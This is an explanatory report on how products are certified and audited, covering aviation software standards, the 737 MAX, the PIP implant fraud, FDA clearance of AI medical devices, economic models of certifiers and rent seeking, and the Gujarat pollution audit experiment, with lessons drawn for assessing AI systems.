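| AI medical devices in the US | In most cases, equivalence to a device already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The public, and makers through fees |
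| Electrical goods around 1900 | Samples of the product | Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers at first, later the makers |

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators allow a fault that would probably destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on a rough calculation. They had observed about one serious accident per million hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults of this kind, so keeping the total at that rate meant limiting each fault to one per billion hours.

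Engineers can use records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will break. They don't give software a failure probability, because it doesn't wear out and testing can't show a rate this low. Instead, they work out how bad its failure would be and develop it with matching care, usually by following DO-178C, an industry standard published in 2011. The standard has five levels. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level E, for software whose failure wouldn't affect the flight or the pilot's workload, has none.

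The developer writes requirements for the program, breaks them down into detailed ones and writes code to meet those. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and each requirement must have a test. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the left and right landing gear are both compressed. The tester has to run it with both compressed, with only the left compressed and with only the right compressed.

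*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes three layers of responsibility. The developer produces the evidence, authorised engineers evaluate it at four stages, and the aviation authority oversees those engineers. In the United States, many of these engineers work for the manufacturer.

Aviation regulators set a quantitative limit for software failures but do not verify that the software meets it, although Levy and Perl present aviation as proof that regulators can do both. Nobody measures an airliner's software against the billion-hour target before it flies. The authority checks how the developer wrote and tested the program, which is stronger evidence than a management-system certificate offers but does not provide a failure rate.

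### A clean record

The process seems to work. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), which concerns the previous version of the standard, reports over 22,000 certified jets in service and no passenger flight on which a software failure led to the loss of the aircraft. If each jet flies 2,500 hours a year, the fleet covers a billion hours in about 18 years. By the rule of three, a billion hours without such a loss would put the rate below about one per 330 million hours. No laboratory could produce evidence like that, but the rate is an average over all the software in all those aircraft, so it can't show that a new program meets the target.

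It also can't show how much credit the standard deserves. Nearly all airliner software goes through the same process, so there is no comparison group, and *The Efficacy of DO-178B* says that 22 years of use had produced no statistical evidence of the standard's effect. Pilots also prevented some accidents. When a unit that supplies flight data failed on a Boeing 777 and upset the aircraft in mid-air, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally.

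*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes an explanation of how a process without measured failure rates could still justify confidence. A program with no faults never fails, however long it runs. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that careful development removed every fault can therefore be at least 90 per cent sure of a failure-free future, and experience in flight adds to that confidence. Suppose the program has already run for some time without failing. If x is the chance that a faulty program would have survived that long, the chance that this one will survive as long again is

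(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is at least 97 per cent for any value of x, compared with 50 per cent for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion.

Justifying the 90 per cent is the hard part. The paper suggests asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems might ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw, or counting how many systems in service have never failed. The count would be better evidence, because certifiers have an incentive to rate their own work highly.

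### Correct software in the 737 MAX

A program can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw in a crosswind, and its right wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before its left. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed, so the aircraft lost those seconds of braking. It ran off the end of the wet runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The tests required at Level A would have confirmed that the software worked as specified.

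The same kind of error contributed to two much worse accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and a faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

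Levy and Perl wrote in 2026 that no airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. The claim is defensible because MCAS did what its requirements specified, but it excludes two crashes in which this certified software pushed the aircraft into a dive. In AI testing terms, MCAS was not robust to a bad input.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and counter it within seconds. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Boeing's safety analyses understated the risk from MCAS and did not fully consider how it could fail, and the FAA had delegated significant parts of the certification to Boeing. An assessor who compared the code with the requirements would have found little wrong. Somebody had to challenge the requirements, and the people best placed to do so worked for Boeing, which had written them.

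The committee's staff, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Although the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, their criticism of the FAA is hard to dismiss as partisan. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the report also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

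The practical case for delegation is that no regulator can employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. But the manufacturer's engineers depend on their employer for their pay and careers, and the regulator can question a design feature only if it understands what the feature does.

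Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rises too high. In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, but required it to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at large manufacturers. Congress also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### Machine learning in aircraft

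DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, doesn't suit neural networks. It relies on tracing code to requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Nobody can trace one of a network's million weights to a requirement, and measuring code coverage shows little because the same few lines run for almost every input.

Levy and Perl report that EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, set up a working group on neural networks in coordination with EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been drafting a joint process standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). The standard was still unfinished in 2025.

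EASA's guidance replaces code tracing with "learning assurance". The developer defines the operational domain, shows that the data cover it, trains the model and tests it on data not used in training. The guidance covers AI that assists the crew or shares tasks with them, provided the model does not keep learning in flight. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness for public comment.

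This resembles the scheme that TÜV Austria developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz, and it can't show that a network meets the billion-hour target either. The first learned systems on airliners will therefore probably do jobs where failure is tolerable or a conventional system can take over.

### Thirteen inspections and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which approved its quality system in 1997 and its implant design file in March 2004. The file named a medical gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a different, unapproved silicone.

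TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The scandal affected about 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands abroad. More than 18,000 of the women in France had their implants removed. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

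The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have detected the fraud at PIP, which TÜV Rheinland had called "undetectable" (AFP, *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial*, 2018). When PIP learned that an audit was coming, it hid the unapproved gel and removed purchases of that gel from its database. But it did not disguise how little approved gel it bought. In 2004 it bought none and made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. The auditors had examined the purchasing department, and asking Nusil would have confirmed the shortfall.

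TÜV Rheinland had a reasonable argument. Auditors normally sample records to see whether a firm follows its procedures. They would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, and allow for existing stocks, to compare gel purchases with production. TÜV Rheinland also argued that until 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' implants. But leftover stock could hardly explain a year of record production in which PIP bought none of the gel, its main ingredient.

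Testing the product could have revealed the fraud without any examination of the accounts. According to the ruling, the commercial court in Toulon had noted that TÜV Rheinland never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents.

Courts disagreed for years about what the certifier owed patients. A French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. The Court of Justice of the European Union then held, in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), that a notified body had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not comply, but had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left their liability to national law.

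National courts then reached different conclusions. In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017. In another case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) ruled that patients could not rely on the certifier's contract with PIP, but it did not rule out a claim in tort. In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held TÜV Rheinland liable and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, or about €40 million in all (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

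In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but told another court to reconsider the period it covered. The appeal judges had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a second ruling that day, it rejected the view that auditors had no duty to arrive unannounced before September 2006. The gel figures, it said, had already justified a visit. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two French rulings of 2024 that take the same approach.

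The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices when they do. The AI Act requires periodic audits by notified bodies but does not require any to be unannounced.

An AI company could easily copy PIP's fraud by giving the auditor one model and its customers another. Server logs showing which version answered customers would serve the same purpose as the gel invoices. An auditor could also buy the service under another name and check whether its answers match the tested model's.

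### AI devices cleared by the FDA

PIP chose its certifier, whereas a company selling a medical device in the United States normally has to satisfy the FDA. A public reviewer has much less incentive to please the company it reviews, but it can enforce only existing requirements.

For most AI devices those requirements are modest. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices listed by August 2024. About 97 per cent came through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't always require testing on patients. The devices' documents reported a clinical study for 56 per cent and stated that there was none for 24 per cent. The rest didn't specify. Only 12 of the 505 reported studies were identified as randomised trials,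 and only 183 gave the device's sensitivity, the proportion of people with the condition whom it correctly identifies.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted all AI medical devices authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 to registered trials, and three to trials of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. They found trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, so they probably missed some. Some devices may also need only an accuracy test, such as a tool that just measures the size of a heart on a scan. But hospitals can seldom learn from a clearance whether the device improves patients' outcomes.

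Two studies examined whether devices with less evidence are more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *JAMA Health Forum*. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the 903 devices from Windecker's study.

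| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3 per cent) | 43 of 903 (4.8 per cent) |
| Link between missing evidence and recall | Odds 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Risk 1.4 times as high if information on a clinical study was missing (0.8 to 3.5) |
| Strongest other link | Maker is a publicly traded company: odds 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6) | Product includes hardware: risk 4.5 times as high (1.9 to 10.7) |

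The 60 devices in Lee's study had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Some 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general, but only 3.4 per cent of AI devices had a recall in that time. The comparison with other devices exaggerates the problem, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

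Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers, although they come from the FDA's own databases.

The later study found weaker evidence that devices with a clinical study are recalled less often. Before adjustment, makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1 per cent of products with hardware, against 2.1 per cent of pure software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. A substantial effect is still possible, because there were only 43 recalls and the statistical method deliberately shrinks weak effects towards zero.

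Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure because somebody has to notice the problem and report it. Public companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' products may also be in more hospitals, where more people can find faults, while a little-used program that misses tumours may never be recalled.

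Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require tests on new patients before clearance, or let a clearance lapse if the maker doesn't supply confirmatory data in time. The second option delays products less and gives the maker a reason to collect evidence once the product is on sale.

### Insurers and the electrical laboratory

In 1893, fire insurers sent the engineer William Merrill to inspect the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. Electric lighting was new, and insurers were paying for the fires it caused. Merrill persuaded them to fund a small testing laboratory, which opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

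UL tested samples of wires, switches and other products and published lists of those that passed. Manufacturers wanted their products listed because insurers and building inspectors relied on the lists. In 1906 UL began a label service, which sent inspectors to factories to check that goods still matched the tested samples, a comparison PIP's certifier never made.

An insurer has good reason to want such tests to be accurate. Suppose it covers 100,000 homes, a tenth of them have the same model of heater, and one in 1,000 of those heaters starts a fire each year. At $50,000 a fire, the insurer pays out $500,000 a year, so it gains from a test that exposes the fault even if the test costs $100,000. It also loses if the laboratory fails safe heaters, because customers may switch to an insurer that accepts those heaters. A maker that pays for the test gains from a pass whether or not the heater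 is safe, at least until fires damage its reputation or lead to lawsuits.

Manufacturers' fees later came to cover UL's costs, although insurers continued to help run it for decades. Its testing business, UL Solutions, has been a listed company since 2024 and earns its income from the companies whose products it tests.

UL's early success is only weak evidence for insurer funding. Wiring rules and electrical products improved over the same period, and nobody compared UL with a similar laboratory funded by makers. A fire insurer also has less reason to care about an electric shock that kills a tenant without damaging the building. A company can also misjudge a risk even when it bears the losses. Boeing had put the cost of the 737 MAX crisis at about $18.4 billion by 2020, according to *Software is infrastructure*.

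When face recognition wrongly flags a shopper, the shopper suffers most of the harm, and no insurer compensates them for the embarrassment. If shops had to compensate people they wrongly accused, and bought insurance against such claims, their insurers would have a reason to ask for the system's false alert rate.

### Known failures and unknown rates

The single, well-documented case of PIP shows that a manufacturer can pass every audit for more than seven years while selling something other than the approved product. Investigators and courts also established how this happened, which is useful to anyone designing an audit of AI companies.

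PIP and the 737 MAX became famous because their approvals failed badly and people found out, so they don't show how common such failures are. Nobody could work that out from TÜV Rheinland's files either, because PIP's clean audits looked just like an honest company's. The studies of AI devices at least cover every device on a public list, but they count recalls rather than devices the FDA should have refused. To find out how often certificates are wrong, someone would have to pick certified products at random and measure them again without warning the maker or the certifier.

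## The economics of certifiers and rents

PIP's patients couldn't tell approved silicone from the cheaper kind, and a shop buying a face matcher can't see beforehand how often it will flag innocent customers. When sellers know much more about quality than buyers do, good products earn no more than bad ones. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this can drive the good products out and even stop trade.

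Akerlof's example was used cars. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 60, only owners of cars with a quality below 60 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 30, which is worth 45 to a buyer, so nobody pays 60. At any price p the average quality is p/2, and buyers value the average car at 3p/4, which is less than p. No cars are sold, although selling them all would produce an average gain of 25 per car.

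With a trustworthy certificate, a car of quality 80 could sell for between 80 and 120. Certifying it is worthwhile if the test costs less than the gain of 40.

Sellers of AI systems can also offer trials and refunds, but a shop would need a very large test to confirm a low false alert rate. If 200 shops each spent £20,000 on tests, they would spend £4 million in total to learn roughly what one laboratory could learn for perhaps £50,000. Certificates also give developers a reason to improve their products. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), the seller raises quality when there is a certifier, though by less than if buyers were fully informed.

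Akerlof also warned that the institutions that solve this problem tend to be few and large, so power can become concentrated in them, "with ill consequences of their own".

### Fees, rents and rent seeking

Suppose a certifier charges £50,000 for an assessment that costs it £40,000, including staff, equipment and a normal return on its investment. If the assessment is useful, £40,000 of the fee pays for that work. The other £10,000 is a rent, because the certifier would offer the same service without it.

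Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*, argued that the harm from monopoly includes the resources spent competing for its profits. Economists had thought the harm was small because they counted only the sales lost to high prices and treated the profits as mostly a transfer from customers to the monopolist. Arnold Harberger put the loss from those missing sales at about 0.1 per cent of American national product in the 1950s, according to the Econlib encyclopedia entry *Gordon Tullock*. A stolen television still works in the thief's house, but the thief's time and the neighbours' new locks are a loss to society. Similarly, if the certifier spends £6,000 of its £10,000 rent on lobbying to keep competitors out, the lobbying produces nothing of value.

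Anne Krueger named this behaviour "rent seeking" in 1974. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* reports her estimate that government regulation in India had created rents worth 7.3 per cent of national income in 1964. Firms competed for import licences by travelling to the capital, bribing officials or hiring them when they retired. Econlib also reports that some Turkish exporters shipped stones abroad and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies.

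If a company pays £40,000 for an audit from which nobody learns anything, the certifier may earn no rent, or excess profit, but its auditors' time is still wasted. An investigator who looked only for excess profit would miss this waste.

Rent seeking can also shape the rules. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, for example through licences that keep newcomers out. Economists call this regulatory capture. Certifiers would gain from a law that makes outside assessment compulsory. Large developers might accept such a law if it hurt their smaller rivals more. A £50,000 certificate costs a company with sales of £100 million 0.05 per cent of its revenue, compared with 10 per cent for a company with sales of £500,000.

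### A certifier that reveals nothing

A certifier doesn't need a law to collect a rent. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a monopoly certifier that decides how much to reveal about the products it examines. In a simple version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its product's quality and gets no value from keeping the product. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect, and they assume that a product without a certificate has a quality of 0.

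Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. If all sellers pay, certified products have an average quality of 50 and sell for 50. An uncertified product sells for nothing, so every seller is willing to pay up to 50 for a certificate. The certifier can therefore collect the entire value of the market without revealing anything about the quality of individual products.

Buyers are no worse off, since they pay 50 for an average quality of 50. Sellers are worse off, because without the certifier they would all have sold their products for 50 and kept the money. But none of them wants to be the only one without a certificate.

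Certifiers can charge their fee because buyers assume that uncertified products are bad. When every seller has a certificate, buyers never see an uncertified product, so nothing corrects this assumption. If they assumed instead that uncertified products were average, nobody would pay for the certificate. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) gives the general rule that the most a certifier can earn from a seller is the product's value to buyers minus what the seller could get without a certificate.

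A certifier that charged everyone the same fee and published each product's exact quality would earn much less. At a fee of 25, only sellers with a quality above 50 would pay. The remaining products would have an average quality of 25 and sell for that, so a seller with a quality of exactly 50 would end up with 25 either way. More generally, at a fee of F, sellers above 2F pay, and the certifier's average income per seller is

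F × (1 − F/50)

This is highest at a fee of 25, where it comes to 12.5, a quarter of what the empty certificate earns.

The certifier has a reason to refuse harmful products. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −20 to 100, with negative numbers for products that do buyers more harm than good. A certifier that passed everything could charge 40, the average. If it refused the sixth of products below zero, it could charge the rest 50 and earn about 41.7 per seller, including those it refused. This matches Lizzeri's general result that a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard. Such a certificate protects buyers from the worst products but doesn't help them choose among the others.

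### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Lizzeri assumed that sellers know their own quality, that buyers can see who took the test and that the certifier always publishes what it promised to reveal. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues point out in *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) that the certifier would earn nothing in this setting if sellers didn't know their own quality. A seller's refusal to be tested would then reveal nothing, so buyers would have no reason to assume the worst. This matters for AI because a developer may not know how its system will perform in a customer's shop.

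But the certifier can profit from uninformed sellers if buyers can't see who took the test and sellers can hide their scores. A seller then has a reason to take the test and hope for a good score. Buyers know this, so they suspect any seller without a score of hiding a bad one. In this model the certifier takes a significant share of the gains from trade even though its information has no social value. Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that the profits of a large certification industry are not in themselves evidence that its certificates make anyone better off.

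Other changes to the model weaken the result. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the certifier still prefers noisy tests but can't take the whole surplus, and buyers learn roughly whether a product is above or below average. Weksler cites work in which the certifier discloses part of what it knows when buyers dislike risk or sellers compete. The fee of 50 is therefore an upper limit from a simple model, not a forecast. In several of these variants, a monopoly certifier can still profit by revealing less than buyers would like.

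### When competition helps and when it harms

A competitor could break up the monopoly in Lizzeri's example. If a second certifier offered to publish exact quality for a fee of 5, a seller with quality 90 would keep 85 instead of nothing, and every other seller with quality above 5 would also gain by switching. The first certifier would have to reveal more and charge less. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure.

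Sellers may prefer a lenient certifier, however. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study sellers who choose among certifiers that differ in how much they favour the seller over the user. Suppose buyers adopt a product only if they expect a quality of at least 60. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, products that pass a mark of 20 have an average quality of 60, which is just enough to persuade buyers. A seller would choose that pass mark over one of 50, but avoid one of 10, which wouldn't persuade buyers. For a weaker type of product, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 80, the pass mark would have to be 40.

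In this example, buyers know how lenient each certifier is, so nobody is fooled. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found a similar pattern in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, where sponsors of better technical standards tended to take them to friendlier endorsing organisations. A company that chooses a lenient certifier may therefore have a good product that needs little endorsement. Lerner and Tirole also find that partial regulation of these choices can do harm when the product is attractive.

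Competition does more damage when some buyers trust certificates without question. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model agencies that rate investments and receive a fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. In this model, one honest agency serves the market better than two. Suppose each agency is right 90 per cent of the time. A bad investment has a 10 per cent chance of a good rating from one agency but a 19 per cent chance of at least one good rating from two, if their errors are independent. The issuer publishes the good rating and hides the bad one. Careful investors notice that a rating is missing, but trusting investors pay too much.

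Agencies may not stay honest either. In the model, an agency inflates a rating if the fee exceeds the future profit it expects to lose from being caught. For example, if it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose £400,000 of future profit, its expected loss is £40,000, so it would inflate a rating for a fee of £50,000. The incentive to inflate grows with the number of trusting investors and the importance of the client. Two honest agencies are still better than a single one that inflates, so the case against competition depends on the monopolist being honest.

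### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Winau, Kaiser and colleagues used game theory to model notified bodies under the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*. In their model, some bodies examine products properly, while others issue "courtesy certificates" without checking. Clients and users can't tell them apart. Price competition pushes fees down towards the cost of the work, and careless bodies drive out careful ones because their costs are lower.

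Sanctions can reverse this. A careless body stays in business if

c ≥ (1 − α) × (h + s) × ϑ

where c is its fee, 1 − α is the share of clients whose products break the rules, h is the damages it would owe, s is the fine and ϑ is the chance that someone exposes a bad certificate. Suppose the fee is €50,000, 30 per cent of clients break the rules and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent. Damages and fines would have to exceed about €3.3 million per bad certificate to drive the careless body out.

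The draft Act specified fines for notified bodies only if they gave authorities false or incomplete information. Article 99 of the adopted Act also covers failures in their assessment duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two limits applies, so a certifier with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000. Even if authorities exposed every bad certificate and imposed the maximum each time, the expected fine would be €45,000 per client, less than the fee. For a certifier of this size, deterrence would have to come from damages or the threat of losing its designation.

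Winau and colleagues also identify a bias in liability. A notified body that wrongly refuses a certificate may have to compensate the provider for lost profits. If it owes nothing to people harmed by a product it wrongly passed, it has a reason to resolve doubts in its client's favour. They argue that German tort law could give those people a claim. But such claims work only if victims can recognise a faulty product, so fines suit hidden faults better. The model overstates the bias because it leaves out the reputation a careful body can build over time.

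The effect of competition depends mainly on what buyers understand and what sellers can hide:

| Model | What buyers understand | How sellers can use the choice | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri | What each certificate reveals | They can't hide a result | Certifiers may reveal everything |
| Lerner and Tirole | How lenient each certifier is | They pick a lenient certifier that buyers still trust | Strong products need less scrutiny |
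| Bolton and colleagues | Some take ratings at face value | They hide bad ratings | Trusting buyers overpay |
| Winau and colleagues | Nobody can identify careless certifiers | They can pass without complying | Careless certifiers win unless sanctions are high |

A police force with its own statisticians might come close to the buyers in Lizzeri's model. A retailer that reads a management-system certificate as proof of accuracy is closer to the trusting investors in Bolton's. The last model best fits compulsory certificates under the AI Act, because a certificate from any notified body gives access to the market. But the Act limits shopping around by requiring providers to declare that they haven't lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

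Bolton and colleagues recommend that clients pay before the assessment, whatever the result, and that agencies publish every rating. They add that regulators would have to oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency paid in advance has little reason to work hard. Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier restricted to flat fees can earn as much as an unrestricted one by issuing vaguer certificates that group weak and strong products together. A regulator that restricts how certifiers charge should therefore also specify what their certificates must state.

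Buyers learn less from a missing certificate if they, rather than sellers, pay for certification. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a seller who would have to pay may have skipped the test to hide a poor product, whereas if buyers pay, a missing certificate shows only that nobody ordered a test.

### Signs of a rent

These models predict signs that an outsider could look for, but each has an innocent explanation too.

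A low failure rate can mean that a certificate is empty, or that companies expecting to fail improve their products first or don't apply. According to *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, covers 96 per cent of the dishwasher market. Asseyer and Weksler argue that a less precise certificate can leave buyers better informed overall, because certifiers charge more for precise ones and fewer sellers buy them. *Coarse Grades* likewise defends pass-or-fail labels as a way to attract voluntary participants. To find out why so few fail, an investigator could submit a product with known faults or measure certified products again, much as researchers rechecked the work of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

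Certified systems may also perform no better than uncertified ones. This would be unsurprising for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on errors. It could also happen because certified systems work in harder conditions, or because uncertified competitors have adopted the same methods. A fair comparison would test both groups on the same images and use many trials, because a small study could easily miss a twofold difference in error rates. If certified systems make one false alert per 10,000 people and the others make two, a laboratory would need about 235,000 independent trials of each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

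A price far above the cost of testing fits the definition of a rent most directly. Bolton and colleagues cite a report that the rating agency Moody's had operating margins of over 50 per cent for six years, three to four times those of Exxon Mobil. But a certifier also has to recover its fixed costs. If it spends £2 million developing a test and then performs 100 assessments that cost it £10,000 each, it must charge £30,000 per assessment to break even, three times the cost of performing one more. Low profits don't rule out a rent, because the certifier may have spent the rent on lobbying.

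Restrictions on who may certify can protect such margins. In 1975 the US financial regulator, the SEC, created an official category of rating agencies, and other authorities then wrote it into their own rules. Mergers reduced the seven agencies in the category to three, and the SEC admitted no new ones until 2003. A legitimate reason for such barriers is to keep out incompetent assessors. More competition could also make results worse. Bolton and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn that found the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, recommends accreditation standards high enough to ensure competence but low enough to admit new firms. A regulator could test whether its standards achieve this by giving accredited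 and unaccredited assessors the same faulty systems and counting how many faults each group finds.

The last sign of rent seeking is a compulsory certificate from which buyers learn nothing. A provider that expects €2 million in profit from the EU would pay almost that much for permission to sell there, even if the assessment were poor. Voluntary certificates can become almost as hard to avoid. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse and leave people worse off overall, mostly for reasons other than the direct cost of certification.

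A compulsory certificate may still protect people who aren't buyers. If every face matcher on sale has one, it won't help a shop choose between them, but shoppers benefit if the requirement has kept the worst products out. Researchers will be able to check this after December 2027, when newly assessed systems will be on sale in the EU alongside older models exempt from assessment. They would have to allow for age, since newer face matchers would probably make fewer mistakes even without a certificate.

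## Experiments and inspections that checked the certifiers

Economic models predict that certifiers will be lenient when their clients choose and pay them. The most thorough test of this was in Gujarat, India, where economists had pollution remeasured at factories that private auditors had just inspected.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who has to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

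Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) for a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

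The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran for two years from 2009. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
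4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

An auditor who repeatedly invents readings is likely to face a back-check, even if the chance each time is only 20 per cent. If the auditor invents one reading at each of 15 factories, and the back-checks are independent, the chance that none of those readings is back-checked is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 3.5 per cent.

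The other 240 factories kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these factories without warning the auditors that they might. The results below cover all the pollutants and are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85 per cent | 67 per cent |
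| According to the back-checks | 56 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 29 per cent | 5 per cent |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but didn't end them. For airborne particles, auditors under the usual system put 73 per cent of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Under the new system, auditors still put 39 per cent of readings there, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

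Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so some may have cleaned up for the audit. This can't explain much of the gap, because factories in the new system could do the same and their gap was far smaller. Cleaning up also wouldn't produce so many readings just under the limit.

The auditors were not incompetent either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one.

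### From honest reports to less pollution

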